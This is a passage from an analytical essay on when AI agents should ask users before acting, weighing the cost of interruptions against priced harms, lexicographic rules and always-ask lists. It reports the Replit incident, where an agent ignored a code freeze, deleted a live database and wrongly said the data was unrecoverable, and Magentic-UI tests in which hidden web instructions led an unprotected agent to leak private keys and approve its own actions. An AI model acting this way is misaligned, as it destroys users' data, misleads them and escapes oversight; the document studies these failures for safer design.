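In a later paper, *BusyBody* (2004), Horvitz, Koch and Apacible report that one participant priced an interruption at $1 when busy and nothing when free. If the system thought this person was 70% likely to be busy, an interruption would cost 70 cents. In the test accounts example, a 5% chance of error gives the report an expected loss of 50 cents, so the agent should ask this user about the report only when the chance that they are busy is below one half. The price of nothing is presumably rounded, since taken exactly it would have the agent ask about every trivial risk whenever the user was free.

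The weak point is the estimate of the person's state. Horvitz and Apacible trained models for two people, using five hours of each person's work. The models correctly identified whether an interruption would have a low, medium or high cost 73% and 64% of the time, compared with 53% and 37% for always guessing the most common level. These accuracies may be too high, because the researchers cut the recordings into two-second pieces and divided them randomly between training and testing, so many test pieces were nearly identical to training pieces. When the researchers swapped the two people's models, accuracy fell to 32% and 28%, worse than always guessing the most common level. A price set on one user's attention may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

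Learning how much an interruption bothers someone also takes up their attention. BusyBody learned by interrupting people to ask whether they were busy, which its four participants found somewhat annoying. *Bayesphone* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2005) took this disturbance into account when deciding whether to ask. Its phone software chose whether to let a call ring or send it to voicemail, using dollar amounts that the user had given for being disturbed and for missing calls from various groups of people. When it was unclear whether the user would attend a meeting in their calendar, the software asked beforehand only if the answer was expected to save more, over all the calls likely to come in during the meeting, than the question cost. If the user did not reply within three minutes, it used its own estimates. Two members of the team used the prototype for four months, but the team did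 not formally test how well it handled calls.

The word budget and the fixed penalty per question that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used in REVOIR are cruder measures of attention. A word budget counts reading and typing, which is reasonable for someone already in a conversation, but it doesn't count the interruption to someone who has left to do other work. A fixed penalty is easy to apply and explain, but it treats a yes-or-no question at a quiet moment the same as a long question in the middle of a meeting.

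| Method | Price of a short question | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Average California wage | 63 cents a minute | Recovery, stress and timing |
| Federal value of local personal travel | 36 cents a minute, or 73 cents if waiting | Lost concentration |
| One BusyBody participant's stated price | $1 when busy, nothing when free | Differences between users |
| REVOIR's word budget | Nothing | The interruption itself |
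| REVOIR's flat cost | 0.0005 of a perfect result | Differences between questions |

The dollar prices for a busy user or an ordinary minute range from 36 cents to $1. Across that range, the threshold for deleting the records moves from about 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 500,000, a factor of less than three, but the two managers in the example disagree by a factor of ten about what the records are worth. A rough price for attention is therefore usually good enough if it includes recovery time, and a designer will gain more by examining the price of harm.

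### From hours to lives

The hardest harm to convert is a death, yet governments convert deaths into money routinely. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The figure for 2024 is $13.7 million, which matches the dollar year of the travel-time value. One can be divided by the other:

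$13,700,000 ÷ $21.80 per hour ≈ 628,000 hours

At these official prices, one statistical life is worth about 628,000 hours of attention, which is 72 years without a break or nearly 38 million one-minute questions. A one-minute question priced at 36 cents would therefore be worth asking whenever it removed a risk of death greater than 1 in 38 million. If attention were valued at the average California wage instead, one statistical life would be worth about 363,000 hours.

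*Departmental guidance* (2021) values a statistical life by what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent, on average, one death. None of them has agreed to die for that sum. The figure also doesn't measure how much a society should spend to rescue a particular person who is trapped or ill, and people commonly want to spend much more in such cases.

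This limitation matters less for an ask-or-act rule than it may seem. An agent that sometimes acts without asking imposes small risks over many decisions, and the designer does not know in advance who will be harmed. The value of a statistical life is meant for pricing risks of this kind. It does not suit an agent that knows its action will probably kill someone, but the rule would stop such an agent at any sensible price of attention.

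Trade-offs between time and safety also arise outside software. The US Department of Transportation observes that safety rules sometimes slow travel, so anyone who assesses such a rule has to compare delays with injuries and deaths. The department set the value of a statistical life at $9.1 million for 2012 and raises it as prices and real incomes rise. A developer who gave an agent a fixed value for harm but updated the value of attention each year would gradually make the agent less cautious.

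The same method can price other losses. A family might pay $100 a year for a backup that removes a 1% annual chance of losing all its photographs. Those figures imply that the photographs are worth at least $10,000 to the family. But the family may have bought the backup out of habit or misjudged the risk, so the inference is unreliable. Another family might have no backup because they never thought about it, which wouldn't mean they place no value on their photographs.

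### Why a severity score is not a unit

Many organisations grade harm without converting it into the same unit as attention and rework. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions in which users approved the agent's actions themselves with sessions in which an automated check reviewed them. A model graded each session's harm from 0 to 10. A 0 meant a fully reversible action within the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

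These descriptions rank harms but do not show how much worse one is than another. If the scores were proportional to harm, a leak of all the company's source code (level 10) would be as bad as about 1.4 incidents of deleted rows (level 7). If each point meant ten times the harm, the leak would be as bad as 1,000 such incidents. Suppose a question is worth asking when the chance of a level-7 harm is above 1 in 1,000. The threshold for a level-10 harm would then be about 1 in 1,400 on the first reading and 1 in a million on the second.

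Severity scores can still support some comparisons without being converted into losses. Among the sessions Anthropic examined, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested. If one system causes fewer harms at or above every level on the scale, it has the lower total loss under any conversion in which a higher score means a greater loss. The result depends on the sample, which contained only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged and in which users had chosen the mode themselves.

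This shortcut is not available for the decision to ask or act, because a question does not appear on the harm scale. One way to connect the two is to ask the people responsible what chance of a level-10 harm they would consider as bad as a level-7 harm that is certain to happen. If they say 1%, a 10 counts as 100 times as bad as a 7. They can then compare a 7 with hours of work in the same way. The method assumes that some such chance exists. Decision theorists call this assumption continuity, and defenders of a strict ranking reject it.

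### Values that may not be comparable

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options are incommensurate, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. One sign is that a small improvement to one option fails to settle the choice. Suppose someone finds neither a career in law nor one in music better than the other. If the two were equally good, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer should make law the better choice. If it does not, they were not equal. Raz also held that valuing something partly means refusing certain exchanges, so that someone who would put a price on a friend's company misunderstands friendship.

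For an agent, the objection is that there may be no fact about how many hours of attention a family's photographs are worth. If so, a designer who writes $10,000 into the rule has invented the number, and the formula makes it look more precise than it is.

Ruth Chang argues that two things can lack a common scale and still be comparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and a slight improvement in one would not put him ahead, so they do not seem equal. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad painter, so composers and painters can be compared. If we imagine a series of painters leading up to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last, it is hard to see how one small step could make comparison with Mozart impossible. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but in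 a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being on a par.

Many decisions to ask or act are clear without an exact price. A minute of attention matters less than a 5% chance of permanently losing a company's records, for example. The difficult cases are those in which the chance of loss is very small. If the two sides are on a par over some range, meaning that neither is better and they are not exactly equal, the threshold for asking becomes a band. A manager might be sure that the records are worth more than $50,000 and less than $500,000, but deny that any figure in between is the right one. If asking costs $1 of the user's time, the agent should ask when its chance of losing the records is above 1 in 50,000 and act when it is below 1 in 500,000. Between those two figures, comparing costs doesn't settle the decision, so the agent needs another rule, such as asking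 whenever the records belong to someone other than the user.

Chang's argument undermines the step from "there is no exact price" to "no comparison is possible", and an ask-or-act rule can work without an exact price. But the argument does not refute Raz entirely. It depends on the claim that a series of small changes cannot turn comparable options into incomparable ones, and a critic can say that the boundary is merely vague. It also does not show that a person who treats friendship as beyond price is making a mistake.

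### Refusing to name a price

People may also reject the conversion because they find it offensive. In one experiment from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), by Philip Tetlock and colleagues, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million to save a child's life or use the money for the hospital's other needs. Participants disapproved of an administrator who chose the other needs. They also thought less of one who saved the child after long thought than of one who did so at once. When the choice was between two children, they thought better of an administrator who took a long time to decide. Tetlock called trading a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred values a tragic trade-off.

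A company that stores "one patient record = $4,000" in an agent's settings should expect the same outrage when someone finds the file. The outrage is a real problem, since people may stop trusting the agent or the company, but it is weaker evidence that the conversion is wrong. In *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2003), Tetlock reported that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as a tragic one. A designer could point out, accurately, that a nurse who answers an agent's needless questions has less time for patients. The records are then weighed against patient care instead of money, although the choice is the same.

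If rewording a trade-off can remove the objection to it, the objection was not a stable judgement about value. But a designer could use the same technique to win acceptance for a bad trade-off. The new description is honest only if the time the agent saves goes to patients.

### When other people bear the harm

A more practical difficulty is that the user saves the time while someone else may suffer the loss. The email to 400 customers has a wrong-action loss of $2,000, nearly all of which falls on the customers. Suppose the user's own share is $100, for the trouble of writing apologies. A user who counted only this share would set the threshold at 1 in 100, but counting the full loss lowers it to 1 in 2,000. If the chance of error is 1 in 500, the user would prefer the agent to go ahead, and the customers would prefer it to ask.

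Pricing attention by wage makes this worse. If an executive's time costs $10 a minute and a clerk's costs 50 cents, the threshold for the same email is 1 in 200 for the executive's agent and 1 in 4,000 for the clerk's. The customers would have to accept 20 times the risk because the sender earns more. The US Department of Transportation works from average incomes, and a designer can similarly use one price of attention for all users when a mistake would harm others. Users could still set their own price for mistakes that affect only themselves.

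The standard reply from defenders of the single scale is that the rule should count every loss at the value placed on it by the person who bears it. If the total benefit exceeds the total loss, the winners could in principle compensate the losers. People also change places, so a customer who receives a mistaken email today may save time through their own agent tomorrow. This reply is fairly strong for road users, who mostly share both the shorter journeys and the risk of accidents, but weaker for people affected by agents. The woman whose husband had Claude Cowork tidy her desktop gained nothing when it acted without asking, and it helps her little that someone could compensate her if no one does.

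Counting everyone's losses therefore corrects the threshold but doesn't change who bears them. Asking the user doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the user can approve an action that harms other people. If the harm is serious and falls on an identifiable person, the agent may need to ask that person, or someone with a duty to protect them. The loss from asking then includes a second person's attention and the delay while the agent waits.

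### Whether every rule already contains a price

The usual answer to all these objections is that a designer cannot avoid putting a value on harm. Any rule that sometimes lets the agent act despite a risk implies such a value, L = K/q*, even if the designer never states it.

An agent's choices to ask or go ahead set upper and lower limits on the price it puts on a harm, but the exact price is known only if the designer has set an exact threshold. If asking costs $1, an agent that goes ahead at a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a record treats the record as worth at most $10,000. If it asks at 1 in 1,000, it treats the record as worth at least $1,000. Some choices are inconsistent with any price. If the agent asks at 1 in 10,000 on Monday and goes ahead at 1 in 1,000 on Tuesday, with the same record and the same cost of asking, the record would have to be worth both at least $10,000 and at most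 $1,000.

Even a consistent threshold does not show what its designer values. A developer who chooses 95% confidence probably picked a round number without believing that every mistake costs $20. Similarly, people who drive to work accept a small risk of death to save time, but this does not show that they regard their lives as exchangeable for time in general. Raz could accept every such calculation as a record of what someone chose, but deny that it shows one option was better.

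The calculation is still useful, and one use of it doesn't require comparing attention with harm. Suppose a company's agent asks before exporting files, where the chance of losing a customer record is 1 in 1,000,000, but merges accounts without asking, where the chance is 1 in 1,000. If the company moves 1,000 questions from exports to merges, and each answer prevents the mistake, it can expect to save one record in the merges and lose a thousandth of a record in the exports. The user answers as many questions as before, and the company loses fewer records. Even someone who thinks a record can't be priced should prefer this change, as long as the questions take equal effort and the records matter equally.

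A designer can also have a reason to make an agent ask that does not depend on the size of the loss. For example, a company may have promised its customers that no software will delete their data without a person's approval. A customer could then fairly complain about an unapproved deletion even if it turned out to be harmless. An analyst could still calculate how much the company spends on questions for each record it saves. The company might use this cost of keeping the promise to decide whether to make such a promise again, but the figure would not mean that the company had agreed to lose a record for that amount.

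## Writing a rule that always asks before certain errors

A company's promise never to let software delete customers' data without a person's approval is a rule about a kind of action. Such a rule can require an agent to act differently than a rule that ranks outcomes would, even though people often describe it as "putting catastrophe first", which fits both kinds of rule.

Under an outcome-ranking rule, the strict form of the lexicographic rule, the agent chooses the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and considers the user's attention only to break ties. Under an always-ask list, the agent asks once before any action of a listed kind and then does what the user says. Suppose catastrophe means the permanent loss of records, and the list covers permanent deletion and messages to people outside the company.

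| Action | Outcome-ranking rule | Always-ask list |
|---|---|---|
| A: reformat the report | Ask if there is any chance of corrupting the only copy of a record | Go ahead |
| B: email 400 customers | Ask only if an email could lead to the loss of a record | Ask once |
| C: delete the records | Ask, and ask again if that would lower the risk further | Ask once |

The outcome-ranking rule handles the emails badly. If no email could cause a record to be lost, asking and acting carry the same risk of catastrophe. The agent then chooses whichever takes less of the user's attention, so it writes to 400 customers without asking, even if there is a 5% chance of a $2,000 mistake. A designer can fix this by using the single-threshold rule to break ties. The agent then weighs attention, rework and complaints on one scale, and only catastrophe ranks above them.

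The deletion causes a different problem. An agent with an always-ask list deletes the records once the user says "yes, delete them". But the user may have misread the question, so some risk remains. Asking a colleague as well would reduce that risk, and not deleting the records would remove it, so an agent that strictly followed the outcome-ranking rule would never delete anything. A defender of that rule could reply that a loss the user has approved is no longer the agent's error. That is a reasonable view of responsibility, but the rule would then depend on who made the decision, as an always-ask list does, and would no longer rank outcomes alone.

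### The axiom that the ranking rejects

Putting a severity score on the same scale as attention required an assumption called continuity. It is one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Take three outcomes, with X better than Y and Y better than Z, written X ≻ Y ≻ Z. Continuity requires that there are probabilities p and r, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

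pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ rX + (1 − r)Z

The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for a gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. In plain words, a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is better than getting the middle outcome for certain if the chance of the best is high enough, and worse if that chance is low enough.

For the deletion, the three outcomes are:

- X: the agent acts and all is well
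- Y: the agent asks and all is well
- Z: the agent acts and the records are gone for good

The question takes a minute, so Y is slightly worse than X and far better than Z. The outcome-ranking rule satisfies the condition on r, since asking is better than, say, a 50% chance of losing the records. It violates the condition on p. For any p below 1, the gamble includes some chance of Z, so the rule ranks Y above the gamble. The ranking switches only when p is exactly 1 and the gamble is certain to give X. On the single scale, the ranking switches at p = 1 − K/L, which is 0.999998 if the question costs $1 and the records are worth $500,000.

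Giving each outcome a single utility number cannot reproduce the outcome-ranking rule. If X is worth 1 and Z is worth 0, the gamble is worth p. Y must be worth less than 1, because X is better, but more than every p below 1, and no number meets both conditions.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 how to represent such preferences with a list of utilities compared in order. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* credits him and Robert Thrall with starting this field. The deletion needs a list of two numbers. The catastrophe score is −1 if the records are lost and 0 otherwise, and the attention score is minus the number of minutes the user spends. Averaging each score separately gives:

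- Acting with error probability q: (−q, 0)
- Asking: (0, −1)

The agent compares the catastrophe scores first and considers attention only if they are equal. It therefore asks whenever q is above zero and acts only when q is exactly zero, because acting then saves a minute. A question that took the user eight hours would score (0, −480) and still rank above acting with a one-in-a-million risk of losing the records.

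A list can have more than two levels, such as deaths, then lost records, then attention. Under the general definition in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1971), one list ranks below another if every level where it has the higher number comes after a level where it has the lower number. A designer can also keep continuity for some outcomes. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* proves a representation for preferences that are continuous within one set of outcomes and allow no trade-offs with outcomes outside it. The repaired rule has this form, with ordinary losses inside the set and catastrophes outside.

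The outcome-ranking rule keeps von Neumann and Morgenstern's other axioms, so it never prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. But this consistency is a weak reason to adopt the rule. Chipman (1960) showed in *The Foundations of Utility* that utilities ordered like words in a dictionary can represent a transitive ordering of any alternatives, including many orderings that nobody would defend. The more serious objection is that nearly every action carries a tiny risk of catastrophe.

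An always-ask list does not follow from this ranking. Suppose the list requires an agent to ask before deleting some records, even though the chance of error is one in a million. The agent then deletes another set with the user's approval, although there is still a one-in-a-thousand chance that the user misunderstood. This is inconsistent as a judgement about outcomes, because the agent takes a minute to avoid the smaller risk but won't take another to reduce the larger one. The list makes sense as a procedure for ensuring that a person considers every deletion once.

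### Which actions belong on the list

The obvious candidates are actions that nobody can undo. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Examples | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file, querying a database | None |
| Reversible | An exact opposite exists | Creating a file, setting a flag | Usually small |
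| Compensable | No exact opposite exists, but a further step can make the result acceptable | Sending an email and then a correction, booking a ticket and cancelling for a fee | Always above zero |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or its cost is prohibitive | Settling a payment, deleting the only copy of some data | No acceptable remedy |

In the test accounts example, reformatting the report is reversible if the agent keeps the old version. Sending the emails is compensable because the company can send an apology. Deleting records that have no backup is irreversible.

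Zhai and colleagues designed the classes for users who change their minds while an agent is working, so developers need to take some care when using them for an always-ask list. They formally define an action as "idempotent" if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Permanent deletion meets that definition, since deleting a record a second time changes nothing. A developer who applied the formula without the description that accompanies it would put the most dangerous action in the safest class. Reading can also do harm without changing anything, for example if an agent opens a file of passwords and passes on the contents.

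The same command can also belong to different classes in different systems. Deleting a folder is reversible only if a complete backup exists, and an agent or developer may be wrong about whether one does. Zhai and colleagues argue that better tools can remove the difficulty of undoing an action, but better planning cannot. If the company's software kept deleted accounts for 30 days, action C would be reversible during that time and might not need to be on the list.

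The number of actions on an always-ask list is a poor guide to how often the agent will ask. Zhai and colleagues define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They claim that a run of n actions will include, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are hard or impossible to undo. This holds only if the agent uses the tools for those actions, on average, at least as often as its other tools. By this formula, an agent with three reversible tools and one that deletes permanently would delete something in at least a quarter of its actions on average. But when Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of tool uses, Claude labelled only 0.8% irreversible, so a list restricted to such actions would rarely have interrupted people.

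### Magentic-UI's action guard

Magentic-UI is an experimental agent from Microsoft Research that can browse the web, run code and handle files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe its action guard, which checks every action before the agent carries it out. The developer gives each type of action one of three labels:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The user must approve it.
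- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling a page. The agent goes ahead.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A separate call to a language model decides whether the user must approve it.

Clicking is labelled "maybe irreversible" because one button may open a menu while another places an order. If the office agent deletes accounts by clicking through a web page, a model therefore judges whether to ask the user first. If the agent has a separate deletion tool, the developer can label it "always irreversible", so asking no longer depends on that judgement. A designer can make the list more dependable by giving dangerous actions their own tools and blocking other routes to the same result.

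Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. Six thought that adding an item to a shopping cart didn't need approval. Four singled out payments as worth an approval request, and one each mentioned sending emails and subscribing to something. Two preferred more approvals than were critically necessary. Four wanted to be able to change the agent's next action, as well as approve or refuse it. The study is small, but it suggests that using the same list of actions that need approval for everyone will annoy some users with its less serious entries, even if they agree on the most serious ones.

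The researchers also tried 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None worked against the standard version. With the protections off, hidden instructions could make the agent send out private keys and log in to its own control page to approve its own actions. An approval system therefore has to be out of the agent's reach. The researchers did not test the action guard separately from the other protections, such as running the agent in an isolated environment, or report how often the guard misjudged an action.

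### The case for a list

The simplest advantage of an always-ask list is that whoever writes it doesn't have to estimate the harm in money. A manager who refuses to put a monetary value on the company's records can still require approval before anyone deletes them. The list still requires some judgement of severity, because Zhai and colleagues' definition of "irreversible" includes actions whose remedy is prohibitively expensive, and someone has to decide what counts as prohibitive. But sorting each kind of action into one of two categories is easier than estimating a loss to within a factor of ten.

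In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that a written policy should determine when an agent must ask. Developers usually score agents on how many tasks they finish, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly does as well as one that checks, and asking may even lower its score. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the resulting incentive to go ahead "compliance bias". They propose that an agent should pause when required information is missing, when it cannot confirm the state of the system, or when a step would have serious consequences and the user has not approved it. This last condition works as an always-ask list. They want company policy to attach it to particular tools, because a model can misjudge what is serious or be manipulated into treating a risky action as routine.

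A list also works when the agent is confident and wrong. Suppose the agent takes "old" to mean accounts created before the system change, while the user meant accounts nobody has opened for a year. The agent carefully checks every creation date and estimates a one-in-a-million chance of error, although it has checked for the wrong thing. The single-threshold rule would let it delete the accounts, but a list would make it ask first, and the user might notice that some of the accounts were in use last week. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a similar failure from Microsoft's AI Red Team, in which an agent told to "get rid of" one record deletes the whole table.

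Such a rule is also easier to audit than a risk threshold. An auditor can check the log for an approval before every deletion. To audit a threshold, they would have to judge whether an agent that estimated a risk of one in a million should have estimated one in a thousand, usually without enough past failures to tell. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend recording each pause with the time, the tool, the missing condition, the user's message and what happened next. An auditor can use such a record to confirm that the agent asked, but would find it much harder to establish whether the user read the question.

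A list helps protect people other than the user because a company can set the same one for everyone. A customer then has the same protection from the executive's agent as from the clerk's. A list also resists a bias that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe in companies that deploy agents. People complain about annoying questions immediately, while the harm from an unauthorised action may come later, affect several parties and be hard to trace to the agent. A team that keeps adjusting a threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to make the agent ask too little. A list doesn't fully protect other people, because the user can still approve a harmful email.

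### A list in the prompt and a list in the software

A developer can write an always-ask list into the agent's instructions or enforce it with software that intercepts each action. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared the two in 144 simulated scenarios involving personnel records and computer servers. In 120 of them the agent should have paused, and in the other 24 the user had already given approval. They tested seven models, with these ranges across the models:

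| Setup | Paused when it should have | Completed the approved task |
|---|---|---|
| No safety instructions | 51–80% | 25–92% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 63–83% | 4–83% |
| Software check before each action | 88–91% | 75–92% |

The software check did better at stopping hazardous actions for every model. The researchers report that most of the remaining failures were cases in which the model declined without trying to use a tool. If so, the score understates the protection, because no action took place in those cases.

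The gain in completed tasks is less certain. With instructions alone, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 approved tasks, compared with 22 when the software check was in place. But in the software condition, the researchers also told the agent in its prompt not to ask again once the user had agreed, which may account for some of the improvement. The comparison with no safety instructions is also uneven, because in that condition the researchers told the agent to proceed efficiently and not delay. Only 54 of the 120 hazardous scenarios depended on missing approval, so the results are only partly about always-ask lists.

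Even the software check used a model for one decision, with a separate copy of GPT-4o reading the conversation to judge whether the user had approved the specific action. Requiring the user to press a button would avoid that judgement, but it would mean asking again after a clear "yes" in the conversation.

### The Replit deletion

An incident in July 2025 tested an ask-first instruction in real use. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, an online platform whose agent writes and runs code. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database, which contained 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr's *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* gives the fullest first-hand account. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted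 in PC Gamer's *I destroyed months of your work in seconds*.

SaaStr had declared a code freeze and given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. A file of standing instructions also prohibited changes "without explicit permission", according to later messages from the agent quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe coding goes wrong as AI wipes entire database* (2025). The agent's messages are weak evidence of why it acted. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent said it had "panicked", but it said this after Lemkin challenged it, and a language model can generate a plausible reason unrelated to what happened. SaaStr's own account supports the more important point that the instructions existed and the agent did not follow them.

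Adding "always ask before deleting data" to those instructions would probably have changed nothing, because they already covered every kind of change. A check in Replit's software could have stopped the command, but only if its developers had included that command in the list of commands to block. Hackaday reports that the command was a database push, which typically updates a database's structure to match the program's code. Developers run such commands routinely, so a list that named only "delete" might have missed it.

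A question might not have helped Lemkin either. SaaStr had not realised that the app's preview and live versions shared one database. If the agent had asked whether it could push a database change, Lemkin might have agreed, thinking that only test data was at risk. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend that a request for approval state exactly what the action will change. Here, a useful question would have had to mention the live records, and the software would have needed to detect that they were at risk.

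The deletion was also recoverable. The agent claimed that the data could not be restored, and Hackaday reported that everything was lost, but SaaStr got the data back. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Because a rollback also discards any later work, the deletion was compensable in Zhai and colleagues' terms. A list limited to irreversible actions might therefore have left it out, even though SaaStr could have lost its data if Lemkin had believed the agent.

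Replit responded by separating the two databases and restricting the agent to the development copy by default. Its current guide, *Development and production*, describes the same arrangement. The separation protects the live records from a mistaken command during development without asking the user anything or relying on the agent to obey an instruction. SaaStr welcomed the change but noted that Replit still had no way to enforce a code freeze.

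The incident is therefore better evidence for enforcing rules in software than for choosing lists over thresholds. Nobody knows what chance of error the agent would have assigned to its command, or whether it would have estimated one at all. A threshold written into the same instruction file could have failed the same way.

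## Deciding how small a risk still requires a question

The main theoretical objection to ranking the prevention of catastrophe above the user's attention is that almost every action, even reformatting a report, carries some chance of catastrophe. A designer who adopts this ranking therefore has to decide how likely a catastrophe must be before the agent asks, and several philosophers have argued that every answer is bad.

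Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used the argument against theories that prohibit certain kinds of act however much good they might do. In their example, a skier is endangering several people, and killing the skier would save them, but nobody knows whether the skier is endangering them on purpose. A theory that forbids killing people who pose a threat unintentionally needs a rule for how sure the rescuer must be that the danger is intentional. In 2016 Jackson and Smith extended the argument to the broader group of moral theories that give duties and rights priority over good results. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, applied it to any view on which one reason outweighs any amount of some lesser good. The outcome-ranking rule is such a view, with avoiding catastrophe as the higher reason and the user's time as the lesser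 good.

Huemer's argument runs as follows:

1. When an action is certain to violate the higher reason, no quantity of the lesser good can justify it.
2. Most real actions have only some probability, p, of violating it, so the theory must say for which values of p the priority holds.
3. With everything else about the case fixed, the priority holds whenever p is above 0, only when p is 1, or whenever p is above some threshold between them.
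4. If it holds whenever p is above 0, the theory is absurdly demanding, because almost any action has some chance of violating almost any such reason.
5. If it holds only when p is 1, the theory almost never applies, because almost nothing is certain.
6. If it holds above a threshold, the theory can permit each of two actions and yet prohibit doing both.

Huemer concludes that we should give up the priority. His main illustration is Elizabeth Anscombe's view that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. A court that had to be certain of guilt could never punish anyone, but a court that may convict on anything less will almost certainly punish some innocent people over many trials, and whoever sets up the system knows this.

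The sixth premise relies on a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is appropriate to do A whether or not you do B, and appropriate to do B whether or not you do A, then it is appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases in which one act changes the effect of the other. Suppose a technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but cutting both would set it off. Cutting the red wire is then right only if she leaves the blue one alone. Punishments of two unrelated defendants do not interact in this way, and neither do two unrelated deletions.

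### The three answers applied to an agent

If catastrophe takes priority only when it is certain, the agent has to ask about deleting the records only when it is sure that deleting them would be a mistake. But then it would not propose the deletion, so the rule would never make it ask.

If avoiding catastrophe takes priority at any probability above zero, the agent must ask before every action. An agent that takes 300 actions in a day would use five hours of its user's time, at one minute per question. Suppose each answer stops nine mistakes in ten. The first question about a deletion might reduce the risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million, and a second would reduce it to 1 in 100 million. Under the outcome-ranking rule, that second reduction is worth any amount of time, so the agent should ask about all 300 actions again, for a total of ten hours. A third round would reduce the risk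 further, and since no number of questions brings it to zero, no number is best under the rule.

The threshold answer fails differently, because its result can depend on how the user divides the request. Suppose the agent must ask about any risk above 1 in 10,000, and the user wants two sets of records deleted, each with a 1 in 15,000 chance of a catastrophic mistake. The agent may delete either set without asking, but the chance of at least one mistake across both is about 1 in 7,500, which is over the limit. The agent therefore has to ask if the user requests both deletions in one message and it treats them as one action, but not if the user sends two messages, even though the records and the total risk are the same.

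### What a cut-off lets through

Despite this problem, a cut-off probability is the usual repair for a rule that would otherwise make the agent ask about everything. The designer picks a chance of catastrophe so small that the agent may treat it as zero. Small risks add up, however. If the agent ignores risks of 1 in 10,000 and carries out 10,000 deletions at that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

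1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

At 300 deletions a day, an agent would reach 10,000 deletions in 34 days and cause one catastrophe on average. In the test accounts example, that catastrophe costs $500,000, while asking each time would have cost $10,000. The single-threshold rule would have made the agent ask, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 is 50 times its threshold for deleting the records. In this case, a rule intended to put catastrophe first protects the records less well than a rule that assigns their loss a dollar cost.

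The 63% figure assumes the mistakes are independent. If all 10,000 deletions depended on the same reading of the word "old", the chance of any catastrophe could be as low as 1 in 10,000, but a wrong reading would cause 10,000 catastrophes. The average number of catastrophes is one in both cases.

The effect of a cut-off also depends on what the designer applies it to. Take a company that runs 100 copies of the agent for 100 days, with each copy taking 300 equally risky actions a day. That makes three million actions. The table shows how much risk each action may carry if the cut-off is 1 in 10,000, and what happens if every action carries that much:

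| The cut-off applies to | Highest risk allowed per action | Average number of catastrophes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | 1 in 10,000 | 300 | Almost certain |
| Each copy's session of one day | 1 in 3 million | 1 | 63% |
| The whole deployment | 1 in 30 billion | 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the cut-off applies to each action separately, the small risks add up until catastrophe is almost inevitable. Applying it to the whole deployment allows so little risk per action that the agent would have to ask about nearly everything, which the cut-off was supposed to prevent. The daily limit is a compromise, but how much a lost record matters has little to do with the length of a working day.

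Huemer considers limiting the total risk of a sequence of acts. He imagines a society that punishes defendants only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the allowed risk. Over millions of trials, even this policy would exceed the limit. If the limit covers everyone's acts together, each conviction makes the next one harder to justify. If each person has a separate limit, the standard of proof depends on who is on the jury. One jury might need to be 95% sure of guilt, while another needs to be 99% sure because its members took a risk in an earlier trial.

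The same thing would happen with agents. Two users could make identical requests, and only the second would have to answer a question, because other copies of the agent had used up the allowance by then. This is less strange for a company than for a jury, because one company runs all the copies and is responsible for what they do together, so it has a reason to limit their total risk. The company can also avoid treating the two users differently by dividing the allowance equally in advance. But that requires knowing how many actions the agents will take in total, and a successful product may have no planned end.

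### A cut-off that depends on the decision

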